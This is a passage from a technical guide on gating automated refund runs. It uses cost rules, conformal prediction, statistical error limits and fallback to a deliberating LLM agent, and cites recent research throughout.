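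The fine-tuned model had learned to apply the cost rule but not to estimate its own accuracy. Even the 84% makes the model look better than it is, because it averages over cost ratios from 2 to 50. When a mistake costs 50 times as much as escalating, the threshold is 98%, and any accuracy estimate between 75% and 85% leads to the same decision. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75% and the estimate can change the decision, the model was right only 48 to 68% of the time. The shop needs a confidence estimate that it has checked against its own refunds, and it gains little by training a model to do arithmetic that one line of ordinary code can do.

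### Why equal risks can need different responses

The cost rule assumes that a review can always prevent the error. Consider two refund runs that each have a 20% chance of failing if nobody intervenes. In one, the plan has just looked up an order, possibly the wrong one. In the other, it has already issued a refund, possibly to the wrong customer, and the shop cannot get the money back.

| | Order looked up | Refund issued |
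|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of continuing | 0.20 × $40 = $8 | 0.20 × $40 = $8 |
| Expected cost with a review | $4 | $4 + $8 = $12 |
| Gain from the review | $4 | −$4 |

A threshold of 0.90 would send both runs to a reviewer, but only the first review is worth paying for. Looking up an order changes nothing, so the reviewer can still correct the first run. The second run has already issued a refund, so reviewing it adds $4 to a loss the shop can no longer avoid. If the shop could recover the money half the time, that review would break even.

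In their survey, Lin and colleagues define this gain for any intervention i after a history h, which is everything that has happened in the run so far:

gain(i, h) = expected value if i happens − expected value if the run continues

An intervention is worthwhile when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A threshold on risk gives the best decisions only if this net benefit rises steadily with the risk. That is true in Chow's setting, where refusing always carries the same penalty and always avoids the mistake. It can be false for an agent, because some runs will fail even with an intervention.

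In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores. They returned an agent to the same point in a task several times and tried each option: continuing, handing over to an ideal expert, or quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. The two kinds of case were mixed throughout the risk scale, so no threshold could separate them.

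Rescaling the agent's confidence cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not bring its decisions any closer to the best ones. Zhang and colleagues then trained the same model on the same inputs to predict the value of handing over instead of the risk of failure. This cut its regret, the average value lost by not choosing the best option, from 0.51 to 0.09.

A further test of this used 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over from a much smaller model. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%, while one that responded to predicted failure handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. The gains were small on two sets of questions where the only intervention was to have the model check its own answer. Even on the household chores, the better controller scored just 0.03 more than quitting every task immediately, on a scale that subtracted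 as much for a failure as it added for a success.

Intervening can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it raised an alarm, the agent either received a warning or had to undo its last action and try again. On HotpotQA, these interventions cut one model's success rate by about 26 percentage points. On ALFWorld, where agents usually failed without intervention, they raised success by at most 2.8 points.

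They explain the difference with three rates. Let f be the share of runs that fail without the monitor, r the share of those failures that the monitor turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate changes by f × r − (1 − f) × d, so the monitor helps only when f is greater than d/(r + d).

When a plan is already reliable, such a monitor can spoil more requests than it rescues. Suppose that 2% of the shop's refunds fail, and that a monitor would rescue 60% of those but spoil 2% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 requests, it would rescue 12 and spoil about 20. It would help only if the plan failed more than 3.2% of the time. Vasudev and colleagues suggest estimating the three rates in a trial of 50 tasks, which suits agents that fail often. The shop would expect only one failure in 50 refunds, so it would need a much larger trial.

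### Learning from actions not taken

A shop cannot measure the gain from intervening from its logs, because they record only what happened after the action the system took. If a reviewer handled a request correctly, nobody knows whether the plan would have handled it correctly too.

*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes SURE-Act, a system that learns from the alternatives an agent would normally leave untried. The researchers used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which an agent uses tools on a user's behalf. They saved its state at 1,036 decision points and made a copy for each type of action allowed there. In each copy, the agent took that type of action and then finished the task in its usual way. The four types were asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. This produced 3,115 outcomes.

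Liu and colleagues then left the agent unchanged and trained a small model to predict three results of each action: whether the task would succeed, the interaction cost, and whether the agent would commit a critical error, meaning an irreversible action without the required authorization. They also trained the model to rank the actions at each point correctly. SURE-Act subtracts weighted penalties for cost and critical errors from the predicted success and picks the action with the highest score.

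SURE-Act raised an 8-billion-parameter agent's score by 0.034 on kinds of task related to its training data. On 89 new kinds of task, the gain ranged from 0.022 to 0.058, depending on agent size. For two of the three sizes, the gain was not clearly above zero once Liu and colleagues allowed for differences between kinds of task. For scale, an agent with SURE-Act scored about 0.45 in one of their tests.

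The gains also depended on limiting how often SURE-Act intervened. Once SURE-Act has chosen the same type of action three times in a row, it gives control back to the agent for the rest of the task. It overrode the agent at about a fifth of decision points with this rule, compared with 93% without it. When the rule was removed, the agent scored 0.071 lower than it did alone. Each training example recorded the effect of a single intervention followed by the agent's normal behaviour, so the data did not cover the effects of repeated interventions.

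Critical errors became more frequent in every test of the final system that reported them, which would be a more serious objection for the shop. The training data were also noisy. When Liu and colleagues repeated the labelling three times, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points.

The shop can compare the plan with the deliberating agent by replaying past requests in a test copy of its systems, since it can't both pay and refuse the same customer. It could run both on 500 old requests, mostly ones near the threshold, and check the results against a reviewer's decisions. This would cost $250 for the agent and up to $2,000 for the reviewers, and would show where the agent succeeds when the plan fails.

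## Can the error rate of automatic runs be guaranteed?

The shop can put a reliable upper limit on the error rate of its automatic runs, as long as new requests resemble the ones it has checked. But the best-known method, conformal prediction, limits errors across all requests, including those that go to a person. The error rate among the automatic runs alone can be much higher, and limiting it requires a different calculation.

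### Conformal prediction with 99 past requests

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities, however badly calibrated, into sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the standard recipe. For example, a refund model might assign a probability to each of three decisions: pay in full, pay in part or decline. The shop wants at most 10% of the sets to omit the right decision.

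1. Take 99 past requests that played no part in training the model, and have reviewers record the right decision for each.
2. Give each request a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right decision. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90, which is the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.75.
4. For each new request, keep every decision with a score of at most 0.75, which means a probability of at least 0.25.

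For the cracked kettle, the model gives 0.96 to paying in full, so the set contains only that decision. For the late parcel, it gives 0.55 to paying in full, 0.40 to declining and 0.05 to paying in part, so the set contains paying in full and declining.

The method works because, if the new request comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the old scores, so the set contains the right decision. The 90% chance holds whatever the quality of the model, but a poor model produces larger, less useful sets.

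The 90% is an average over all the groups of 99 requests that the shop might have drawn. For the one group it did draw, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

### KnowNo, a robot that asks for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used these sets to decide when a robot should act alone. In one example, a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, has a language model propose four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter from A to E, and KnowNo uses the probability of each letter to build the set. If the set contains only one option, the robot follows it. Otherwise, the robot shows the set to a person, who chooses.

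KnowNo was calibrated on 400 scenarios, which took about four hours to label for tasks with several steps. To give 99% confidence that a cutoff based on those scenarios would keep failures within the target, the cutoff was made stricter than the target required. For a target of at most 15% failures, this means calibrating to about 11%.

In a task with several steps, KnowNo scores a whole run by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct choice. If the correct choices in a past run had probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.88, the run's score is 0.60. Calibration then works as before, with one score per run, and the resulting cutoff applies at every step of a new run. If the correct choice with the lowest probability passes the cutoff, the others do too, so every set contains the correct choice. The steps can depend on each other in any way, because the method calibrates whole runs.

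Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots that sorted food by a person's tastes or did small jobs in an office kitchen.

| | Sorting food | Kitchen jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans | 76% | 87% |
| Completed tasks | 74% | 76% |
| Completed tasks if the robot never asked | 38% | 51% |
| Steps on which the robot asked | 58% | 67% |
| Tasks in which the robot asked | 92% | 67% |

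The plans met both targets, but in the kitchen the robot often failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee assumes that the robot's chosen actions work. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) removes this assumption by using complete attempts at a task to calibrate the threshold for asking, so a fumbled action counts as a failure. The shop should do the same, since a payment can fail after a correct decision.

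KnowNo also needed a lot of human help to reach its targets. The robot asked for help at least once in 46 of the 50 sorting tasks. A 75% target allows 12 failures in 50, so the robot could have failed all four tasks it did alone and still met the target. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5 in the kitchen scenarios, plan success stayed at 87%, but the share of cases needing help rose from 67% to 86%.

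Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, extended the approach to teams of robots. The robots choose in turn, each with its own prediction set, so the user can see which robot needs help. Less of this work covers office procedures. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, study quality management in drug manufacturing. They cite KnowNo as evidence that the approach is viable, but say that using such methods to control agents during live processes is an open problem.

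### Errors among the automatic runs

Suppose the refund gate worked like KnowNo, with a 90% target, and half of the 1,000 daily requests produced a set with one member and so ran automatically. The right decision could be missing from 100 sets. If all 100 were among the 500 automatic runs, 20% of those runs would be wrong, costing $4,000 a day. In general, the error rate among automatic runs can be as high as the overall miss rate divided by the automation rate.

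This worst case is plausible because when the model is confidently wrong, the set contains a single wrong decision and nobody reviews it. A reviewer does see requests whose sets have two members, and can stop them if neither decision is right.

The two rates are easy to confuse. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, use a related method, conformal risk control, for agents that operate phones. A trained model estimates the risk of each tap or typed entry, and the system holds back any action whose risk is above a threshold. It uses the loosest threshold that satisfies

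(harmful actions the threshold would have let through + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of labelled actions and α is the target. Feng and colleagues write that a target of 1% means that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But the formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the system held back. If it held back half of 10,000 proposals, 100 harmful actions could still get through, which is 2% of the 5,000 it executed. If it held back 90%, the figure could be 10%.

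Conformal risk control requires a quantity that never decreases as the confidence threshold drops. The number of wrong automatic runs meets this condition, but the error rate among automatic runs can fall. In the previous section, lowering the threshold for Score A from 0.92 to 0.91 added one correct run, which reduced the error rate from 12.5% to 11.1%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, introduced a method without this restriction. For each candidate threshold, it assumes that the true error rate is too high and calculates how likely the observed result, or a better one, would then be. It accepts the threshold only if that chance is small. Here are invented results for the shop, which wants an error rate of at most 2% among automatic runs and 95% confidence:

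| Threshold | Automatic runs checked | Wrong | Observed error rate | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 4.4% |
| 0.90 | 800 | 12 | 1.5% | 19% |

The shop starts with the strictest threshold and works down the table until one fails the 5% test. It can therefore use 0.95 but not 0.90. The observed error rate at 0.90 was below 2%, but a gate with a true error rate of 2% would produce a result that low about one time in five.

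The shop has to fix the order of the tests before it sees the results. Without a fixed order, it could divide the 5% equally among the three tests, which is called a Bonferroni correction. Each threshold would then have to pass at 1.7%, and only the 0.98 threshold would.

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, measured how much these precautions matter. They tested models that return a probability for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a message is harmful or a document is relevant. The system acted when the risk looked low and otherwise took a cautious default, such as blocking the message. They compared three ways of setting the threshold across 47 model-dataset pairs and six target error rates from 5% to 50%. The error rates below cover only cases where the system acted.

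| How they set the threshold | Settings with a measurable error rate | Share over the target | Average excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the model's probability at face value | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 |
| Chose the loosest threshold that met the target on labelled cases | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 |
| Used Learn then Test with 90% confidence | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 |

Choosing the loosest threshold that looked acceptable failed about half the time, because such a threshold often looks acceptable only by luck. Learn then Test was much safer, but it found no acceptable threshold in 129 of the 282 settings. At a target of 5%, it found one in only 10 of 47 settings. Without an acceptable threshold, a shop would have to send every request to a fallback until it had more data or a better confidence score.

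A single guarantee can cover a plan and its fallback together. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a system in which a language model grades answers and, when it is uncertain, tries a second way of judging before it abstains. One error limit covers the verdicts accepted from either method, and the system accepted more verdicts than one with a single method. The shop could likewise set one limit on the combined errors of the plan and the deliberating agent, if it checked a sample of both.

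### How many clean runs are enough?

The simplest guarantee comes from a gate whose automatic runs have shown no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A 1% limit therefore takes about 300 clean runs, and reviewing them would cost $1,200.

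A single failure raises the number of runs needed for the same limit from 299 to 473, and two raise it to 628. *Learning What to Skip* (2026) gives a real example from a system that skips unnecessary steps in multi-agent workflows. In one set of 100 tasks, the shortcuts never made the result worse, and the upper limit on the rate of worse results was 3.7%. In another set of 100, they made one result worse, and the limit was 5.4%. These limits come from a slightly more cautious formula than the rule of three.

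A good plan can also fail the test. If the plan's true failure rate is 0.5%, well within a 1% limit, the chance of 300 clean runs is only 22%. The shop should prepare to check more runs than the minimum.

To meet a 1% target, conformal risk control needs 99 cases without a harmful action, while the rule of three needs 299. Conformal risk control needs fewer because it limits the average rate of harmful actions over all the samples the shop might have drawn. The rule of three limits the chance that the shop's own sample contained no harmful actions by luck when the true rate was above 1%. That guarantee is more useful for a gate that the shop will set once and use for months.

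Limits on the average size of a loss can need far more data than limits on the number of failures. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, limit the average harm from tool calls that an agent makes without any check, where each harm is a number from 0 to 1. Their formula adds a safety margin to the observed average:

√(ln(K/δ) ÷ 2n)

K is the number of thresholds tested, δ is the accepted chance of being wrong and n is the number of records. With one threshold, a 1% limit and 95% confidence, the shop would need about 15,000 clean runs instead of 299. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues could not certify a limit below 0.014 with 40,000 records, although the true average harm at that setting was 0.0035. With 160,000 records, they could certify a limit of about 0.009. The shop would do better to count wrong refunds than to average their costs.

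An overall limit is also a poor guide to rare cases. If only 15 of the 300 clean runs were split payments, the 95% upper limit on their error rate is 18%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the parts of a tool call. The text of an email can safely draw on a stranger's message, but the recipient's account number should not. If a guarantee covers the whole call, many harmless fields can hide failures in a dangerous one. The paper therefore gives each type of field its own threshold and error limit. In tests with six language models, including simulated attacks, this method stayed within the separate limits more consistently than the alternatives. For the refund call, the shop could set a much stricter limit for the account and the amount than for the wording of the confirmation.

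### Do new requests resemble the checked ones?

All these guarantees assume that new requests come from the same source as the checked ones. Suppose 99% of automatic runs are simple refunds, which go wrong 0.5% of the time, and 1% are split payments that the gate wrongly lets through, which go wrong 20% of the time. The overall error rate is about 0.7%. If gift cards become popular after Christmas and split payments rise to 10% of automatic runs, the error rate rises to 2.45%, even though the plan handles each kind of request as well as before. A later section covers how to detect and repair such shifts.

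The checked requests should also be independent of each other. Three hundred refunds for the same faulty batch of kettles are closer to one piece of evidence than to 300. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) measured the effect when many answers concerned the same problem. One policy accepted 1,724 answers to 391 problems, and nine were wrong. Treating the answers as independent gave an upper limit of 0.91% on the error rate, while counting each problem once gave 1.62%. Across 11 policies, counting each problem once raised the limit by a factor of 1.26 to 2.58. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues use only one tool call from each run when they calibrate.

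### Is the right option on the list?

A conformal set can contain only decisions the system considered. If the only options are refunding the card and declining, no cutoff will put the right answer in the set for a customer who paid half with a gift card. KnowNo handles this with a fifth option, "an option not listed here", which counts as the right answer whenever the other four are wrong. A person then supplies the missing action. The guarantee still holds, provided the calibration cases include such situations about as often as they occur in use.

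The fifth option, "not listed", can be chosen too often when good options are hard to list. Wang and colleagues found that, as robot teams grew, a language model proposing joint actions for the whole team was less able to suggest valid ones, and plans often ended with "not listed". Their own system avoids this by having each robot choose from a fixed list of its skills. A refund procedure can use a fixed list for decisions such as approve or decline, but not for the amount, which could be any number of dollars and cents.

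Methods that limit errors among accepted cases don't need a list. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a system that translates instructions into a single formula in formal logic and calibrates how often its gate accepts an incorrect one. The shop could treat a completed refund the same way, as one result that is either right or wrong.

### Do people answer correctly?

KnowNo's guarantee includes tasks that people help with, so it assumes that those people choose correctly. If the refund gate sends half of its requests to reviewers who are wrong 5% of the time, the reviewers can add as many as 25 errors per 1,000 requests. That lowers a guaranteed success rate of 90% to 87.5%.

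A limit on automatic errors depends on the labels reviewers gave to the checked runs, but not on what they do with escalated requests. If reviewers overlook a fifth of wrong refunds and never mark a correct refund as wrong, 300 checked runs in which they found no errors support a limit of 1.25% instead of 1%.

### Did the shop choose the threshold fairly?

The shop can't pick the threshold that did best on a set of runs and then calculate an ordinary error limit for it from the same runs. It has to choose the candidate thresholds beforehand, as in Learn then Test, or use separate runs for picking the threshold and calculating the limit. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) uses separate data to select the error limit itself, splitting the training data and leaving the test cases untouched.

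Later changes to the gate can also invalidate a guarantee. Zhang and colleagues note that a limit on the average harm of all accepted calls doesn't guarantee the same limit for a smaller group chosen from them, because the harmful calls may be concentrated in that group. If the shop certifies its gate and then adds a rule that sends small refunds to the deliberating agent, the remaining automatic runs could have a higher error rate than the certified rate.

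Waiting for a good result is another unfair way to choose which runs to count. A plan that fails 2% of the time has a 0.2% chance of completing a particular set of 300 runs without a failure. But if the shop watches 1,000 runs a day and waits for any 300 successes in a row, it will see them after about three weeks on average. The rule of three applies only if the shop decides which 300 runs to count before it knows their results.

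A team that wants to monitor the error rate continuously needs a method that accounts for repeated checking. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) introduced one and tested it on a stream of health-care exam questions with an error limit of 30%. The system answered 90.9% of the questions, 2.4 times the share that Learn then Test allowed, and its running error rate never exceeded the limit in 20 repetitions. The limit was easy to meet, because a system that answered every question would have been wrong about 28% of the time.

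## When does falling back on a deliberating agent pay?

Falling back on a deliberating agent pays when it avoids enough of the plan's mistakes to cover its fee. For the refund shop, the agent has to be at least 1.25 percentage points more accurate than the plan on the requests the gate refuses. Its accuracy on all requests is a poor guide because the refused ones are usually harder. The agent also has to start from the right point in the procedure, which is simple before a run but difficult once the run may have moved money.

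### Taking over before or during a run

If no stored plan matches a request, no steps have run yet, so the agent reads the customer's message and handles it from scratch. A needless fallback at this point wastes $0.50 and some of the customer's time, but the shop can later learn a new plan from the trace of the agent's run.

Now suppose the plan is refunding the cracked kettle. It has found the order, checked eligibility and computed the $38. It sends the refund request, but the payment system times out, so the shop doesn't know whether the refund went through. If the agent now receives only the customer's original message, it will look up the order, perhaps find no refund because the record is out of date, and pay another $38.

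To avoid this, the agent needs a record of the run:

| Part of the record | Kettle refund |
|---|---|
| Completed steps | Order found, eligibility checked, $38 computed |
| Evidence | The order record, the time the plan read it and the return rule it applied |
| Step in doubt | $38 refund to the card, sent at 2:02 p.m. with reference K-117, no reply |
| Open commitments | The customer expects a refund and has no confirmation |
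| Safe to repeat | Order lookup, eligibility check, payment status query |
| Unsafe to repeat | The refund request, unless the payment system recognizes the reference |
| Hard to undo | A second refund, or an email confirming the wrong amount |

The evidence passed to the agent should include what the tools returned as well as what the plan concluded. If the plan looked up the wrong order, the agent can discover that "eligible for $38" is a mistake only by looking at the order itself. Another reason not to hand over conclusions alone is that, in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, wrong answers in the record led models to make further mistakes. The agent should also recheck any fact that may have changed since the plan checked it.

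When a refund request times out, the deliberating agent should first query the payment status. If the refund went through, the agent sends the confirmation and the run is complete. If the payment system rejected the refund, the agent can correct the cause and send it again. If the system has no record of the refund, the request may still be on its way, and the agent can resend it safely only if the payment system treats two requests with the same reference as one. Suppose 70% of refunds that time out have gone through. Resending them all without checking would then cost an average of $28 per refund in double payments, while a status query costs almost nothing.

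Sometimes the agent finds that a completed step was wrong and has to undo it. If the plan reserved a replacement kettle by mistake, the agent can fully reverse the error by releasing it. But it can only offset a mistaken payment or email, by asking the customer to return the money or by sending a correction. Engineers call these offsetting steps compensating actions. The shop should write one for each tool in advance, or note that none exists, because an agent that invents its own remedy, such as charging the customer's card, could make matters worse.

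In the telephone-company tests, Vatsa and Eiers's controller handed control to the language model one turn at a time. The model received its usual instructions and tools, along with the whole conversation so far. The controller then read the model's reply, updated its own record and took over again on the next turn if it could. It also checked the model's actions, and if the model tried to transfer a customer to a human too early, the controller blocked the transfer and listed the remaining checks. It did this up to three times per conversation and then let the transfer through. The shop could block a second refund in the same way, but it should never allow one just because the agent keeps trying.

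### How the fallback share limits the saving

Vatsa and Eiers derive a formula for how many times cheaper decisions become when a system solves them once and reuses them:

R = 1 ÷ (B/(N × T) + ρ + f + a)

All costs are in units of one model call. B is the one-time cost of building the plan, N is the number of conversations and T is the number of decisions in each, so the first term is the building cost per decision. The reading cost, ρ, is the cost of turning each new message into facts the plan can use. The fallback share, f, is the share of decisions that go to the model, and the checking share, a, is the share it double-checks.

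In the paper's example, a plan covers 120 situations with four possible moves each. Building it takes one model call per move, or 480 calls. Each conversation has three decisions, and ρ and a are both 0.02. After 1,000 conversations with a 3% fallback rate, building the plan has taken 480/3,000 = 0.16 calls per decision, so R is 1/(0.16 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.02), or about 4.3. With more conversations, the 0.16 term approaches zero and R levels off at 1/0.07, or about 14.

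| Fallback share | After 1,000 conversations | After 10,000 | Eventual limit | Shop's daily cost at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.3 times cheaper | 11.6 | 14.3 | $35 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 6.4 | 7.1 | $70 |
| 25% | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 | $145 |

The last column is based on the $500 a day that the shop would pay to send every request to the agent. The formula includes the cost of making decisions but not the cost of mistakes. Reducing the fallback share from 10% to 3% would save $35 a day, which is less than the cost of one wrong refund. If the shop did this by lowering its confidence threshold, one extra mistake a day would wipe out the saving.

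The fallback share also depends on how long the agent keeps control. Suppose each of the five refund steps has a 3% chance of needing the agent. If the agent handles only the steps that need it, f is 3%. If it keeps control until the end of the run, it makes about 8.6% of all decisions, and the limit falls from 14 times cheaper to about eight times cheaper. Difficult cases may also take more than one ordinary model call. If each fallback cost twice as much, the limit at 25% fallback would fall from 3.4 to about 1.9.

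A company can estimate the fallback share f before deploying a plan by replaying a draft of it over old logs and counting the decisions the plan could have made. In the telephone-company tests, the controller could have made 98% of Claude Opus 5.5's decisions. On software repairs, where most of the work is writing code, a similar controller could have made only 15 to 22% of the agent's decisions. That leaves a fallback share of at least 78%, so the average cost of a decision can fall by a factor of at most about 1.3, even if reading and checking are free.

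When f is low, the cost of building the controller is easy to recover. The telephone-company controller saved $0.48 per conversation on one set of tests, so a controller that cost $1,000 to build would pay for itself after about 2,100 conversations. At the same saving per request, the refund shop would recover even a $10,000 building cost in three weeks.

### Waiting for a model or checking in the background

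A fallback adds delay as well as expense. In *AgenticCache*, Kim, Wu and Tambe (2026) tested agents that move objects, cook and solve puzzles in simulated environments. Each agent keeps a cache of which plan usually follows another, such as putting an object in a container after picking it up, and the conditions under which it did. If no entry fits, the agent waits for a language model to supply a new plan, which then joins the cache.

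The cache had a usable entry at least 73% of the time on household tasks for teams of robots, and over 66% on puzzles, but only 39 to 46% on cooking, where plans varied more. Each miss added five to seven seconds on the household tasks and nine to 29 seconds in the other environments. Even so, the system cut total running time by an average of 65% and token use by 50%, compared with agents that waited for the model at every step.

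It saved so much time partly because the model also worked in the background. While an agent carried out a cached plan, the model checked the choice and replaced the plan if the check failed. On the object-moving tasks, a fixed cache without these corrections had a success rate of 24%, compared with 70.7% for the full system.

The refund shop can use background checks only for steps that it can reverse. An agent that walks towards the wrong room can turn around when the correction arrives, but the money from a refund may be gone within nine seconds, so the model has to finish its check before the payment. Kim and colleagues note that cached plans can also go stale, for example when another agent has already taken the object. The refund plan would be out of date in the same way if a colleague had just refunded the kettle by phone, so it needs to read the refund status again immediately before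 paying.

### Thinking again when confidence is low

The system in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* falls back on more reasoning by the same model. At each step, the agent outputs its confidence and an explanation of its uncertainty. If the confidence is below a threshold, the model makes three new attempts to address that uncertainty, and the system picks the action with the best combination of agreement and confidence. If the result is still uncertain and the agent had only its last few steps as context, the system gives it the full history and tries again.

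On 140 simulated household tasks, this raised the success rate from 63.6% to 74.3%. The system solved 20 (39%) of the tasks that the ordinary agent failed and failed five (nearly 6%) of those it solved. By Vasudev and colleagues' formula, a fallback with those rates helps only if more than about 13% of runs would otherwise fail, so it would do more harm than good to a refund plan that fails 2% of the time.

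More frequent reflection also brought diminishing returns. In a version with limited memory, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 increased the share of steps that triggered reflection from 43% to 79%. The agent solved six more tasks and used 1,270 more model calls. When the threshold was raised again to 0.95, the agent solved only two more tasks and used another 1,064 calls.

High confidence after reflection is weak evidence that the problem is resolved. Confidence rose after more than 90% of reflections, and it often rose more in failed runs than in successful ones. In some failed runs, the model had settled on a plausible but wrong plan while reflecting. If the refund agent reflects on "the blue one" and then reports 90% confidence, the gate should accept that confidence only if the agent has found a new fact.

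*DenoiseFlow* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) decides how much effort to spend on a problem by measuring how much five interpretations of it differ in meaning (their semantic entropy). If the interpretations mostly agree, the system follows a single path. If they differ somewhat, it tries up to seven paths in parallel, and if they differ a lot, it looks for the step that caused the disagreement and restarts from there. On mathematics, programming and reading questions, this cost 40 to 56% less than always trying a fixed number of paths, with about the same accuracy.

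But the system produces all five interpretations even for easy problems. It averaged between 7.6 and 9.8 model calls per problem, depending on the benchmark. On three of the benchmarks, a version without the parallel paths cost a twentieth as much and scored 81.6 on average, compared with 85.1 for the full system. For a shop with a cheap and reliable plan, measuring doubt this way could cost more than the plan saves, which would put ρ above 1 in the cost formula.

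### Predicting which fallback will help

A gate with several fallbacks has to predict whether the plan will fail and choose which fallback to use. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four methods on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, using the same model throughout: a single attempt, repeated self-correction, a planner-executor-reviewer team, and a group discussion. On a held-out tenth of the problems, success rose from 56.3% for the single attempt to 88.9% for the discussion, but the discussion used 34 times as many tokens.

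After the single attempt, they asked the model for the probability that its answer was correct. This confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.885. They then tested whether it could also identify the problems on which each more resource-intensive method was worth using. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve. Random guessing would score about the share of problems given in the middle column.

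| What the confidence had to identify | Share of problems | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The single attempt is wrong | 43.4% | 0.895 |
| At least one costlier method would succeed where it failed | 36.0% | 0.768 |
| The team succeeds after both cheaper methods fail | 8.8% | 0.167 |
| Only the discussion succeeds | 4.2% | 0.104 |

The last two scores are better than guessing but far too low to be used for choosing a method. Asking a model to choose directly didn't solve the problem. Cautious selection rules often picked a method that was too weak, while some larger models picked one that used more resources than necessary on 63 to 71% of problems.

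A simpler gate kept the single attempt if the model had been at least 70% confident beforehand, and otherwise used self-correction. It solved 78.0% of the held-out problems with an average of 45,000 tokens, compared with 622,000 for the discussion. Using self-correction on every problem solved 78.5% with 47,600 tokens, so the gate saved only about 5% of the tokens. A shop should therefore compare its gate with always using the good fallback that uses the fewest tokens.

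A more expensive model isn't always a better fallback either. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared GPT-5 with Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller open model, on 30 tool-use tasks. Each solved about 60%, but GPT-5 cost 15 times as much per solved task. On tasks that required a choice based on an earlier result, as refunds do, GPT-5 solved 51% and Gemma 53%. With only 45 paired runs of those tasks, either model could still be more than ten points better than the other. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but the shop should run the same comparison on its own refused requests before paying for a stronger one.

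### When the fallback fails too

All four methods failed on 7.3% of Yang and colleagues' problems. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 0.15% of problems. Some problems are harder than others, and the four methods also used the same model, so they shared its gaps in knowledge.

A refund plan and its fallback can share a weakness in three ways. They may lack the same fact, such as the shop's policy on late parcels, which reasoning can't supply. They may depend on the same tool, so that an outdated order record causes errors in both. They may also share a model. If the shop learned its plan from the agent's past runs, the plan contains the agent's habitual mistakes, and falling back on that agent repeats them.

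Suppose the gate refuses 100 requests a day, and the plan would get 20 of them wrong. With an agent that is right 95% of the time, the shop expects five wrong refunds, at a total cost of $50 + 5 × $40 = $250. Sending the requests to reviewers would cost $400. But suppose ten of the plan's 20 mistakes come from an outdated record that the agent also reads. The agent then gets those ten wrong, along with 5% of the other 90, and the total rises to $630. Reviewers are then cheaper, provided they can see a correct record.

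To find such overlaps, the shop has to measure the agent's accuracy on requests that the plan got wrong. It can then change whatever the plan and the agent have in common. A different model may avoid the first model's recurring errors, but it will still use an outdated record. A second source for the order data helps whichever model is used.

### Retrying, replanning, asking or stopping

| Response | When it fits | When it fails |
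|---|---|---|
| Retry the step | The fault is temporary and repeating the step is harmless | The same input will produce the same mistake |
| Replan with the agent | The facts are available but the plan has no step for them | A fact is missing or a tool is down |
| Ask the customer | Only the customer knows the missing fact | The answer is in the shop's systems or policy |
| Stop safely | Nobody knows what an action did, or nothing else fits | Nobody picks up the stopped case |

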